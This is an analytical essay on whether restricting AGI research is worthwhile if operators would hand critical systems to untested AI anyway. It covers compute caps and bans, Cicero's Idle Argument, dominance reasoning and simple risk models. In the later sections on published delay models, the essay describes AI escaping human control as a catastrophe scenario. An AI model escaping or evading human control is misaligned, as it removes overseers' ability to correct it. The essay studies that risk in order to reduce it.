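# Is restricting AGI research justified if people would use AI carelessly anyway?

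## What restricting AGI research means, and where carelessness comes in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Several companies are trying to build one. Critics who fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe want to restrict the research. One objection, the futility argument, is that restriction would gain nothing because careless use of AI across society would cause a catastrophe anyway. For example, the operator of a national power grid might buy a capable AI system and put it in charge of balancing supply and demand, although nobody has tested it for that job. A ban on AGI research would not stop the purchase if the system was already on sale.

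In the hypothetical grid case, a developer decides to create a system with certain abilities, and an operator separately decides to rely on it. Restricting AGI research affects the developer's decision, but the carelessness in this example is the operator's.

### Definitions

Restriction means any deliberate limit on research towards AGI, from a voluntary slowdown to an enforced ban. What it would cover depends on the definition of AGI, and definitions differ. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) uses the term for systems that perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones. It contrasts these with "narrow" systems for a single field such as chess, though Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that this division is a simplification. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI by three properties, all at or above top human level: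 autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Under this definition, a system that outperforms experts but needs constant supervision is not AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as human-level performance across all cognitive domains, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It focuses on ASI, but proposes halting development before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, since that could speed the way to ASI.

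A critical system is one whose failure can cause mass harm, such as a power grid, a financial market or nuclear command. Careless handover means giving an AI control of a critical system without testing it as thoroughly as the potential harm warrants. The AI need not be AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in the American stock market that rapid automated trading contributed to, as an example of narrow software doing harm before a human supervisor could react.

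Handover in this sense differs from the political question of whether machines should ever govern, because a handover can have full democratic approval and still be careless if nobody has checked how the system behaves. The political question caused a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejected a report about a debate over eventually giving superintelligent systems some decision-making power. He wrote in a post that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

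Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. The flash crash came nowhere near that, and most grid failures would not either. So a careless handover can be costly and even deadly without being a catastrophe. Anyone who argues that careless handovers lead to catastrophe has to explain how, for instance through a failure that spreads across many systems or an AI that people can no longer switch off.

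### From research to handover

There are five stages between an idea in a laboratory and an AI system in a control room, and different people are in charge of different stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research | People look for better algorithms and training methods | Researchers, their employers and their funders |
| Training | A developer runs a large computation that gives a model its abilities | The developer's management |
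| Testing | Evaluators measure what the model can do and how it behaves | The developer, together with any outside evaluators it admits |
| Release | The developer puts the model to work internally or offers it to customers | The developer's management |
| Handover | An operator gives the model control of a critical system | The operator, within the rules of its own regulator |

Use can also speed up research, because developers use new models internally, partly to help build the next ones, sometimes before any customer sees them. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to improve the capabilities of later models, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

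Amodei wants federal law to give public authorities a role in the middle stages. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he proposes that companies assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that proved too dangerous. But the regulator would not learn from this whether a utility had tested a permitted model on its own network before connecting it to the switchgear. Laws on the use of AI would cover that decision.

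In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates three things that safe development depends on. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast danger, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Restricting AGI research is a form of capability restraint. An operator's care in using a finished product would be a fourth factor, which a society could lack even if it were strong in the other three.

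### What counts as untested

Whether a system is untested is a matter of degree. A developer may have tested a model's mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and outside evaluators may have checked it for particular dangers. The mandatory tests in Amodei's proposal would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control over the system and national security, UA.News reports. A model could pass all of them without the grid operator knowing how it would react when two transmission lines fail in a heatwave and a sensor gives false readings.

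General results carry over poorly because nobody can predict a model's behaviour by examining its internals. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which engineers cannot read as they would read code. Scher and colleagues write that no one can say with any certainty how a model would act in situations that differ from its training. Better evidence for the grid would come from testing the model in a simulation of that network, and then having it advise human controllers through a season of real demand while they keep the final say. Some uncertainty would remain, and an update to the model would make part of this evidence out of date.

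For this reason, the definition of careless handover ties the standard of testing to the possible harm rather than to a fixed list of tests. The same evidence may be more than enough for a model that drafts tomorrow's demand forecast for an engineer to check, but far too little for one that can open circuit breakers by itself.

### Forms of restriction

The mildest form is a voluntary slowdown, in which a developer trains or releases a model later than it could. Anthropic, for example, recently decided to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. The company can lengthen or end such a delay as it sees fit.

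A developer can also favour safety research, which tries to make models behave as intended and to detect when they do not, over capability research, which enables them to do more. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. This slows capability research by taking people away from it, without forbidding any line of inquiry. The two kinds of work overlap, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between them when it applies its 14-day rule.

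A cap on training compute goes further. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It is a convenient target because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A cap can be a fixed number or depend on safety. Amodei has called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also wants developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass successive thresholds. It suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman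 Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Hardware could enforce a cap too. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, so people could keep using existing models during a pause of perhaps ten years. Two of the researchers describe the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

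The most severe form of restriction is a ban, which makes certain research illegal regardless of the hardware it runs on. One country can outlaw AGI research within its borders, but that achieves much less than ensuring that nobody anywhere pursues it.

### What two proposals would forbid

Aguirre wants governments to require standard accounting of the compute that developers use to train and run AI, and then set hard limits on both. The limit on training would keep systems from becoming too powerful, and the limit on operation would keep them from running too fast. Law would impose the limits, and security features inside the chips would help enforce them. The most capable and dangerous systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could develop or deploy them.

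Besides prohibitions, Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove them at fault. More limited systems would have safe harbours from this rule. "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks the full combination of the three properties, would stay legal as long as engineers kept it controllable. Aguirre's rules would therefore apply directly to the grid case if the operator chose a top-tier system, while a weaker or more specialised product would get lighter oversight.

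Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a stricter plan in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the agreement would:

- prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs free;
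- prohibit concentrations of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities;
- prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification of the agreement.

Developers had already trained models above the training limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues put the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at roughly 4 and 5 times 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would forbid anyone from training comparable models at that scale again. It would explicitly exempt safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades, and coalition members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting the offending project.

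The research ban is the most controversial part of the proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it because better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, right at the prohibition line, would by then take about 10²², and its developer would no longer need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Without a research ban, the cap would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary consumer computers.

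The agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI, so a grid operator could still buy models that existed when it took effect. The date of a restriction therefore matters. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, because once such a model existed, governments would need more invasive measures to control inference as well as training.

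### Capabilities and calls for restraint in late 2026

Anthropic released its frontier models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude's help. The next day the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, will wait at least two years after publication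 before it considers an award.

In Aguirre's terms, the proof is strong evidence of intelligence but weaker evidence of autonomy, because Alpöge steered the search. A grid operator could infer little from it about whether to trust an AI's decision to cut power to half a city, because software checked every step of the proof and no comparable checker exists for that decision.

Development has also sped up. In the weeks before Amodei's essay of 30 November, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reports that METR's researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI.

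In that essay, Amodei asked for legislation to slow frontier AI development but called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Hours later, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which society could relax as confidence in safety measures grew. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this was not enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which studies how to slow AI development, he called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft as one possible deal. Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

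## The argument that restriction gains nothing

Anyone who calls for a pause in AI research, as Lifland did in December 2026, assumes that it would make a catastrophe less likely. Supporters of the futility argument deny this. They may take the danger of AI just as seriously, but they expect careless operators to bring it about whatever happens in research. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

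1. A catastrophe would come from handing critical systems to AI, not from AGI research as such.
2. People are willing to hand critical systems to AI that nobody has adequately tested.
3. Restricting research does not change that willingness.
4. Willing people will find some AI system able to cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore restriction does not lower the risk of catastrophe.

In the grid case, the operator buys the most capable system on the market to save on control-room staff. After a ban on AGI research, the most capable system is weaker, but the operator still buys it. If that system can also cause a failure that spreads to water, hospitals and food supplies, the ban has not prevented the disaster.

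### A strong and a weak reading

The strong reading of the conclusion is that restriction does not change the probability of catastrophe at all. The weak reading is that restriction lowers the probability, but by too little to matter.

A single counterexample can refute the strong reading. If one operator would have caused a catastrophe with an AGI but would not cause one with the weaker substitute, restriction has lowered the risk, provided it has not raised the risk elsewhere. Such examples do not refute the weak reading, but its supporters need to estimate the reduction in risk and set a standard for how small a reduction is negligible. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition, a catastrophe kills at least ten million people, so lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save at least 10,000 lives on average. Restriction could still be unjustified if its drawbacks were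 large enough, but the objection would then rest partly on those drawbacks and not only on the small reduction in risk.

The claim that restriction would hardly help may well be true, but it is easily confused with the stronger claim that restriction is pointless. The stronger claim follows only if the drawbacks of restriction outweigh its small benefit.

### Who has held the premises

The numbered version is a reconstruction. It brings together claims that various people have made separately, often in support of some other conclusion.

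Alexander Kruel interviewed some of them by email for the community blog LessWrong. From 2011 to 2013 he published answers from more than thirty people, most of them AI researchers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his final list of questions, which covers when human-level AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve itself and how likely it is to cause human extinction. Those who mentioned human folly did so unprompted, since Kruel did not ask whether people would deploy AI without testing it.

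Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, came close to the futility argument. He told Kruel that clever AI posed no danger, and that if AI ever did wipe out humanity, the most likely reason would be that "the AI was too stupid and we relied on it too much". This includes premise 1 and much of premises 2 and 4, since the harm comes from people's reliance and a poor system is enough to cause it. But Bentley was explaining why people should stay calm, because he thought there was no real risk and would be none for a very long time, whereas supporters of the futility argument predict a catastrophe that research policy cannot prevent.

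Other respondents blamed people more generally. Michael Littman, who studies how machines learn from rewards, answered that if society collapsed, it would be because people were being stupid, not because machines were being smart. David Plaisted, a computer science professor, thought the form of government and the character of those in power mattered more than the technology.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect many similar remarks, including one they attribute to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who said in 2014 that the problem was how the actuator is used rather than the algorithm. An actuator is the part of a system that acts on the physical world, such as a motor or, in the grid case, a circuit breaker. Lanier's remark is premise 1 in its simplest form. The survey is polemical and quotes sceptics in short extracts in order to rebut them, so it is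 better evidence that people say such things than of exactly what each of them believes.

Premise 2 is more controversial, and its opponents include well-known sceptics about AI risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who could not imagine people putting AI into widespread use before testing it thoroughly. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker mocked doomsday scenarios for assuming that people are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI yet "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe without testing". Plaisted also expected people to worry enough about misuse to take precautions. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that some faults only show up once a product is on the market, as with self-driving cars, and that developers may rush to sell. These are all judgements about how people would probably behave, and none rests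 on a count of what operators have done.

Pinker's point and the futility argument can each lead someone to oppose restriction, but a critic cannot use them together. If Pinker is right, people will test AI properly and there is less to fear from it, whereas premise 2 is that they will not test it properly.

Premise 3 is easy to take for granted, since a limit on training runs does not change a utility's purchasing rules. Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, made a similar point to Kruel. He said the danger was mostly on the human side, and that "irrespective of what machines can or cannot do" people would go on being lazy and self-righteous. However, he was thinking of wars over water and land, not careless handover.

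Some people who fear AGI accept premise 4. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that a limited AI can still be destructive, perhaps more so than a general one, because it has no ethical code. They take this as a reason to do more safety work now, while a supporter of the futility argument takes it as a reason not to bother with restriction.

Outright resignation is also common, but it tends to concern something other than careless use. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote one writer who believes that once AI surpasses human intelligence, "our only hope is to ask nicely". This writer despairs of controlling a superintelligence, no matter who builds it or how carefully. Littman's doubt was about safety research. He called it futile to study AGI safety seriously before anyone understands AGI, and compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Neither claim depends on careless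 operators, and someone could accept both and still want to restrict AGI research, since a person who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence has an obvious reason not to want one built.

### Whether the conclusion follows

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The futility argument is invalid, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten operators are all willing to hand a critical system to an untested AI. Without restriction, they buy AIs that each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With restriction, they are just as willing but can only buy weaker AIs, which each have a 1 per cent chance. All four premises are true here: the danger comes only from handover, the operators are careless, restriction has not changed them, and each has found an AI able to cause a catastrophe. Yet if the chances are independent, restriction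 reduces the probability of at least one catastrophe from about 40 per cent to about 10 per cent, so the conclusion that restriction gains nothing is false.

The mistake is to infer the outcome from willingness alone. The risk also depends on how many operators find a system that seems worth buying, how much damage it can do, how often it fails and whether people can recover when it does. Premise 3 is only about willingness, and premise 4 means only that at least one dangerous system is available.

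A supporter could strengthen premise 4 by claiming that careless people will eventually cause a catastrophe. Suppose the 5 and 1 per cent are now yearly chances of catastrophe for society as a whole. If nothing else changes, catastrophe is practically certain in the long run at either rate, so restriction does not lower the probability that it ever happens. But the average wait is 20 years at the higher rate and 100 years at the lower one. Several more generations would live in safety, and they would have time to get better at testing AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a related principle, that progress is bad if it shortens the time people have to solve the safety problem without helping to solve it. So restriction could gain something even if it could not prevent the catastrophe.

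To reach the strong conclusion, a supporter needs a much more demanding fourth premise, such as that careless handovers would cause catastrophes just as often and just as early under restriction as without it. This could be true if the AI already on sale were certain to cause a catastrophe before an AGI could. It could also be true at a lower level of risk if weaker systems were perfect substitutes for AGI, so that every dangerous handover of an AGI would be replaced by an equally dangerous handover of a weaker system. This premise makes the argument valid, but it is very nearly the conclusion. It is also mainly a claim about what weaker AI can do, and no amount of evidence that people are careless would establish it.

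The weak reading requires only that background risk, the probability of a catastrophe that restriction would not prevent, makes up nearly all of the total risk. Such a catastrophe need not involve AI. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, told Kruel that other threats to humanity, such as climate problems and microbes, were so much greater that if people survived all of those, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. If he was right, restriction could prevent only a small share of all catastrophes, even if every operator tested AI carefully.

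Premise 1 also weakens the case for restriction less than it seems to. William Uther, another of Kruel's respondents, compared AI to guns and asked whether guns, people or gun manufacturers kill. Someone can blame the person who fires and still expect fewer deaths where there are fewer guns. Similarly, the operator's decision may be the last step before a catastrophe, but an earlier decision to build the system can also be a cause.

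A catastrophe may also happen without an operator. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that developers may have to build and activate an artificial brain to test it properly. If such a system did catastrophic harm during the test, the harm would come from research, and premise 1 would be false.

### The Idle Argument

In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, Cicero records a similar argument against calling a doctor when you are ill. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and your fate will come about whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero explains that philosophers called this the Idle Argument because anyone who followed it would do nothing in life.

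Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate, so he had to answer the argument without denying fate. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple events from complex ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because the son can only come about through that act, so the act is fated too. A patient's recovery may also be complex, since she may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

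The argument "If careless handover is going to destroy us, it will do so whether or not we restrict research" has the same flaw. People cannot hand over a system that nobody has built, and research affects which systems exist. Even a fatalist would have to consider that the catastrophe might come about through the research, in which case it would be wrong to say that it will happen whether or not we restrict research.

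Unlike the Idle Argument, the futility argument includes a causal explanation of why the act makes no difference. Another of Cicero's examples shows where this helps. Milo, a famous wrestler, cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent, so it would be wrong to conclude that he will wrestle there whether or not he has one. But he does not need any particular opponent, because if one man drops out, another can take his place. A supporter of the futility argument can similarly argue that an operator who cannot have an AGI may use last year's model instead. Chrysippus' reply does not refute this, because whether last year's model would be as dangerous is a question about technology.

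### Why "catastrophe either way" misleads

People sometimes defend a choice by showing that it turns out better whatever happens. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. Its attraction is that nobody has to estimate any probabilities. Applied to AGI research, it might look like this:

| | A catastrophe happens | No catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict research** | Disaster, and people miss the benefits of AGI until then | Safety without the benefits of AGI |
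| **Do not restrict** | Disaster, but people enjoy the benefits of AGI until then | Safety with the benefits of AGI |

The bottom row is better in both columns, so restriction seems to be a mistake whether or not a catastrophe is coming. But the choice of row can change the probability of each column. The philosopher Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) discusses the same error in an argument popular in London during the wartime bombing. Either a bomb is going to kill you or it is not. If it is, precautions are useless, and if it is not, they are unnecessary. People still went to the shelters, because sheltering made them less likely to be killed.

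The table leaves out the effect of restriction on the probability of catastrophe. Let *p* be that probability without restriction and *q* the probability with it. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the loss from restriction itself, including the benefits that people give up. The expected loss is *pL* without restriction and *qL* + *C* with it, so restriction is better when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *C*. Anyone who reads the answer off the table has assumed that *p* and *q* are equal. That is the strong reading of the futility argument, so the table cannot be used to prove it.

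Dominance reasoning is safe when the choice does not affect which column comes true. Premise 3 suggests suitable columns, because if it is correct, restriction has no influence on whether people are careful or careless:

| | People are careful | People are careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict research** | They test weaker AI before relying on it | They rely on untested weaker AI |
| **Do not restrict** | They test AGI before relying on it | They rely on untested AGI |

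The bottom row is no longer clearly better. It may well be better in the left-hand column, since people who test AGI properly can enjoy its benefits at less risk. In the right-hand column, the answer depends on whether untested AGI is more dangerous than untested weaker AI. If it is, carelessness is a reason for restriction, since we would have less need to worry about which systems were on sale if we could trust grid operators to test whatever they bought.

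Bentley would presumably have disagreed, because he thought stupid AI was the dangerous kind. A more capable system might understand the grid better and make fewer errors, even if nobody had tested it. On this view, a careless operator is safer with an AGI than with a weaker product, just as a careless patient is safer with a good doctor than a bad one. The comparison assumes the AGI is trying to do what the operator wants, which is one of the things testing is supposed to establish.

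### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

If weaker AI really were more dangerous in careless hands, restriction would make matters worse, which is a different objection from futility. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished the two in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of arguments against political reform. The futility thesis is that a reform will have no noticeable effect on the problem, the perversity thesis is that it will make the problem worse, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Hirschman accepted that each objection is sometimes correct, but he thought that opponents of reform used them far too readily.

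All three occur in arguments about AGI. The fear of displacement, in which restricted research moves to less careful developers or countries, is an example of the perversity thesis. Amodei made a version of this argument when he said that he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist whom Kruel interviewed, thought that if AI did cause human extinction, it would be as part of a military doomsday device. He thought the best defence was for the rest of the world to become "as smart as possible as fast as possible". If so, slowing research down would weaken the defence. His scenario involves handing over a critical system to AI, so he shared something like premise 1, but he drew a conclusion from it that the futility argument does not support.

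Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, gave Kruel an objection closer to the jeopardy argument. He observed that physics, chemistry and biology have all produced possible ways to exterminate humanity, and asked whether people should have paused those sciences, or done without fire, until someone had proved them safe. He admitted that AI could lead to human extinction, but he objected to a safety standard that would also have ruled out most of the discoveries people now depend on.

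Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible", meaning that governments and companies could not bring one about. The futility argument is a different objection, because it is supposed to hold even if every laboratory complied. Better monitoring of chips would help to answer Amodei's objection, but it would do nothing about a grid operator who is content with existing models.

The strong reading of the futility argument contradicts the perversity thesis, because restriction cannot both leave the risk unchanged and increase it. Hirschman noticed a similar tension in older debates. People who predict perverse effects picture a society that reacts violently to interference, while those who predict futility picture one that barely reacts. The weak reading fits much better with the jeopardy thesis, because a small reduction in risk may not be worth a large sacrifice. Someone who argues this way has to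 estimate both the reduction and the sacrifice, and evidence that operators are careless is not enough to estimate either.

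## How much restriction could change the risk

The reduction in risk is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without restriction and *q* is the probability with it. A simple model can show what makes this difference large or small. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### A model of careless handover

The model has four probabilities:

- *a* is the probability that a dangerous AI system becomes available;
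- *c* is the probability that, if it is available, somebody carelessly hands it a critical system;
- *h* is the probability that a catastrophe follows such a handover;
- *b* is the background risk, for example from a pandemic or the careless use of weaker AI.

A catastrophe through the dangerous system requires all three of *a*, *c* and *h*, so its probability is *a·c·h*. People avoid catastrophe altogether only if they escape both this one and the background risk. If the two are independent, the total probability of catastrophe is

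P = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *a·c·h*)

Suppose *b* is 5 per cent, *c* is 90 per cent and *h* is 30 per cent. If *a* is 80 per cent, the dangerous system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 21.6 per cent, and P is 25.5 per cent. If restriction lowers *a* to 50 per cent, P falls to 17.8 per cent, even though the operators are as careless as before. The table compares this society with one in which operators test nearly everything.

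| | Careless operators (*c* = 90%) | Careful operators (*c* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| P without restriction (*a* = 80%) | 25.5% | 7.3% |
| P with restriction (*a* = 50%) | 17.8% | 6.4% |
| Reduction in P | 7.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Background risk that would cancel the reduction | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The reduction in risk equals (1 − *b*) × *c* × *h* × the cut in *a*, so it is proportional to *c*. If a careless handover is nine times as likely, the same restriction prevents nine times as much risk. In this model, carelessness is therefore a reason to restrict research, although supporters of the futility argument cite it as a reason not to.

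Carelessness is as good a reason to make operators more careful as it is to restrict research, because *a* and *c* play the same role in the formula. A testing rule that cut *c* from 90 to about 56 per cent would also lower the risk by 7.7 points, without limiting research.

### When carelessness works through background risk

A supporter of the futility argument can reply that careless operators misuse weaker AI too, so carelessness also raises *b*. A higher *b* makes restriction less valuable, since keeping AGI off the market does not help people who suffer a catastrophe from something else. But the effect is gradual. With careless operators, restriction still lowers the risk by about 4 points when *b* is 50 per cent, and the reduction drops below one point only when *b* is close to 90 per cent.

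Suppose careless use of weaker AI is the only background risk, and that it leads to catastrophe 30 per cent of the time. Then *b* is 3 per cent in the careful society and 27 per cent in the careless one. Restriction lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points in the careful society and 5.9 in the careless one, so it is still much more valuable where people are careless. In this version, more carelessness makes restriction more valuable until *b* reaches 50 per cent. Above that, catastrophe would be so likely anyway that the benefit shrinks.

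Restriction is harder to justify if it raises *b*. In the careless society, an increase from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent would cancel its benefit. *b* could rise through displacement, or because operators who cannot get an AGI use a weaker system instead. In the example, restriction removes the dangerous system in 30 cases out of 100. If operators in those cases used a weaker AI just as carelessly, and it was half as likely to cause a catastrophe, P would be 21.7 per cent and half the benefit would remain. The whole benefit disappears only if the weaker AI is as dangerous as the system it replaces. If operators are careful, an increase in *b* of less than one percentage point would cancel the benefit.

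### Factors that move together

Multiplying *a*, *c* and *h* is valid because *c* is conditional on the system being available, and *h* on somebody having carelessly handed it control. However, the example also keeps *c* and *h* constant while *a* falls, and in reality the factors are not independent. A public debate about restriction might make operators more cautious. If *c* fell to 80 per cent as a result, P would be 16.4 per cent instead of 17.8. Or operators might decide that whatever the law still allows must be safe. Even if all of them became careless, P would be 19.3 per cent, still well below 25.5.

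Carelessness and damage are probably correlated as well. An operator that skips testing may also neglect manual controls and backup power, which makes a failure harder to contain. If so, multiplying the averages of *c* and *h* understates the risk. For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, *c* is 90 per cent and *h* is 50 per cent, while in the other both are 10 per cent. The averages are 50 and 30 per cent, which multiply to 15 per cent. But the chance that an available system causes a catastrophe is 45 per cent in the first future and 1 per cent in the second, which averages to 23 per cent.

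Nobody has measured any of the four probabilities. Researchers can observe how operators behave now, which is evidence about *c*, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate *h* from.

### What delay can achieve

Restriction may only postpone a dangerous system. The formula doesn't include time, so modeling delay requires a hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is 1 − e^(−*H*).

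Suppose the hazard is 5 per cent a year when the system becomes available, and then decays at a continuous rate of 0.1 a year as people learn to test and contain it. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, so the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. The effect of a delay depends on what happens to the starting hazard in the meantime:

| Delay | Learning during the delay | Yearly hazard on arrival | Total risk |
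|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 39% |
| 5 years | None | 5% | 39%, five years later |
| 5 years | Half as fast as after arrival | 3.9% | 32% |
| 5 years | As fast as after arrival | 3.0% | 26% |
| 10 years | As fast as after arrival | 1.8% | 17% |

All of the reduction in total risk comes from what people learn during the delay. If they learn nothing, a five-year delay gives them five years of safety, and then they face the same odds. Longer delays bring diminishing returns. With full learning, the first five years lower the risk by 13 percentage points and the next five lower it by 9.

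It is debatable how much people can learn about a system that does not exist yet. A grid operator could use the five years to rehearse manual control and develop tests on weaker models, but it could not discover a fault that appears only in an AGI. Someone who thinks most important faults are of that kind should expect a result closer to 39 per cent than to 26.

### Published models of delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a much more detailed model of the same trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

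The model covers 18 months at one AI laboratory, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its probability is 75 per cent if the laboratory goes at full speed.

Gan divides the danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues. Gan writes about AI that escapes control rather than operators who skip tests, but a model already used in a control room would pose a similar continuing danger.

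Safety research reduces both hazards for all later models. Gan assumes that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining hazard. A year's pause at the start then cuts the later cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The total is 0.511, or a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Gan chose the 8.3 per cent to reproduce the fall from 75 to 40 per cent, so the fall is not independent evidence that pauses work. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The project offers them "for the sake of example" and describes its uncertainty about the difficulty of making AI safe as high. The figures also refer to a different policy, under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The assumption that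 this policy can be treated as a one-year pause is Gan's own. Other estimates of the danger are far lower, including the medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers that Gan mentions.

In Gan's model, a short pause lowers the risk if the knowledge gained in a month, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of pausing for that month. This condition is easily met at the start but fails from about month 16, because the current AI model is already dangerous by then and little development remains to be made safer.

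Gan also examines what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's model, a slowdown can then increase the risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of the laboratory's compute stretches the 18 months to 30, so people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. In the simple delay model, the total risk would stay the same, because no dangerous system is in use until the delay ends.

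A complete pause at the start has the opposite effect, even if nobody learns anything. A year's pause lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because chips keep accumulating during the pause and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This result is fragile because it depends on advancing twice as fast creating only twice as much step hazard per month, and Gan accepts that a rushed catch-up could be more dangerous than that.

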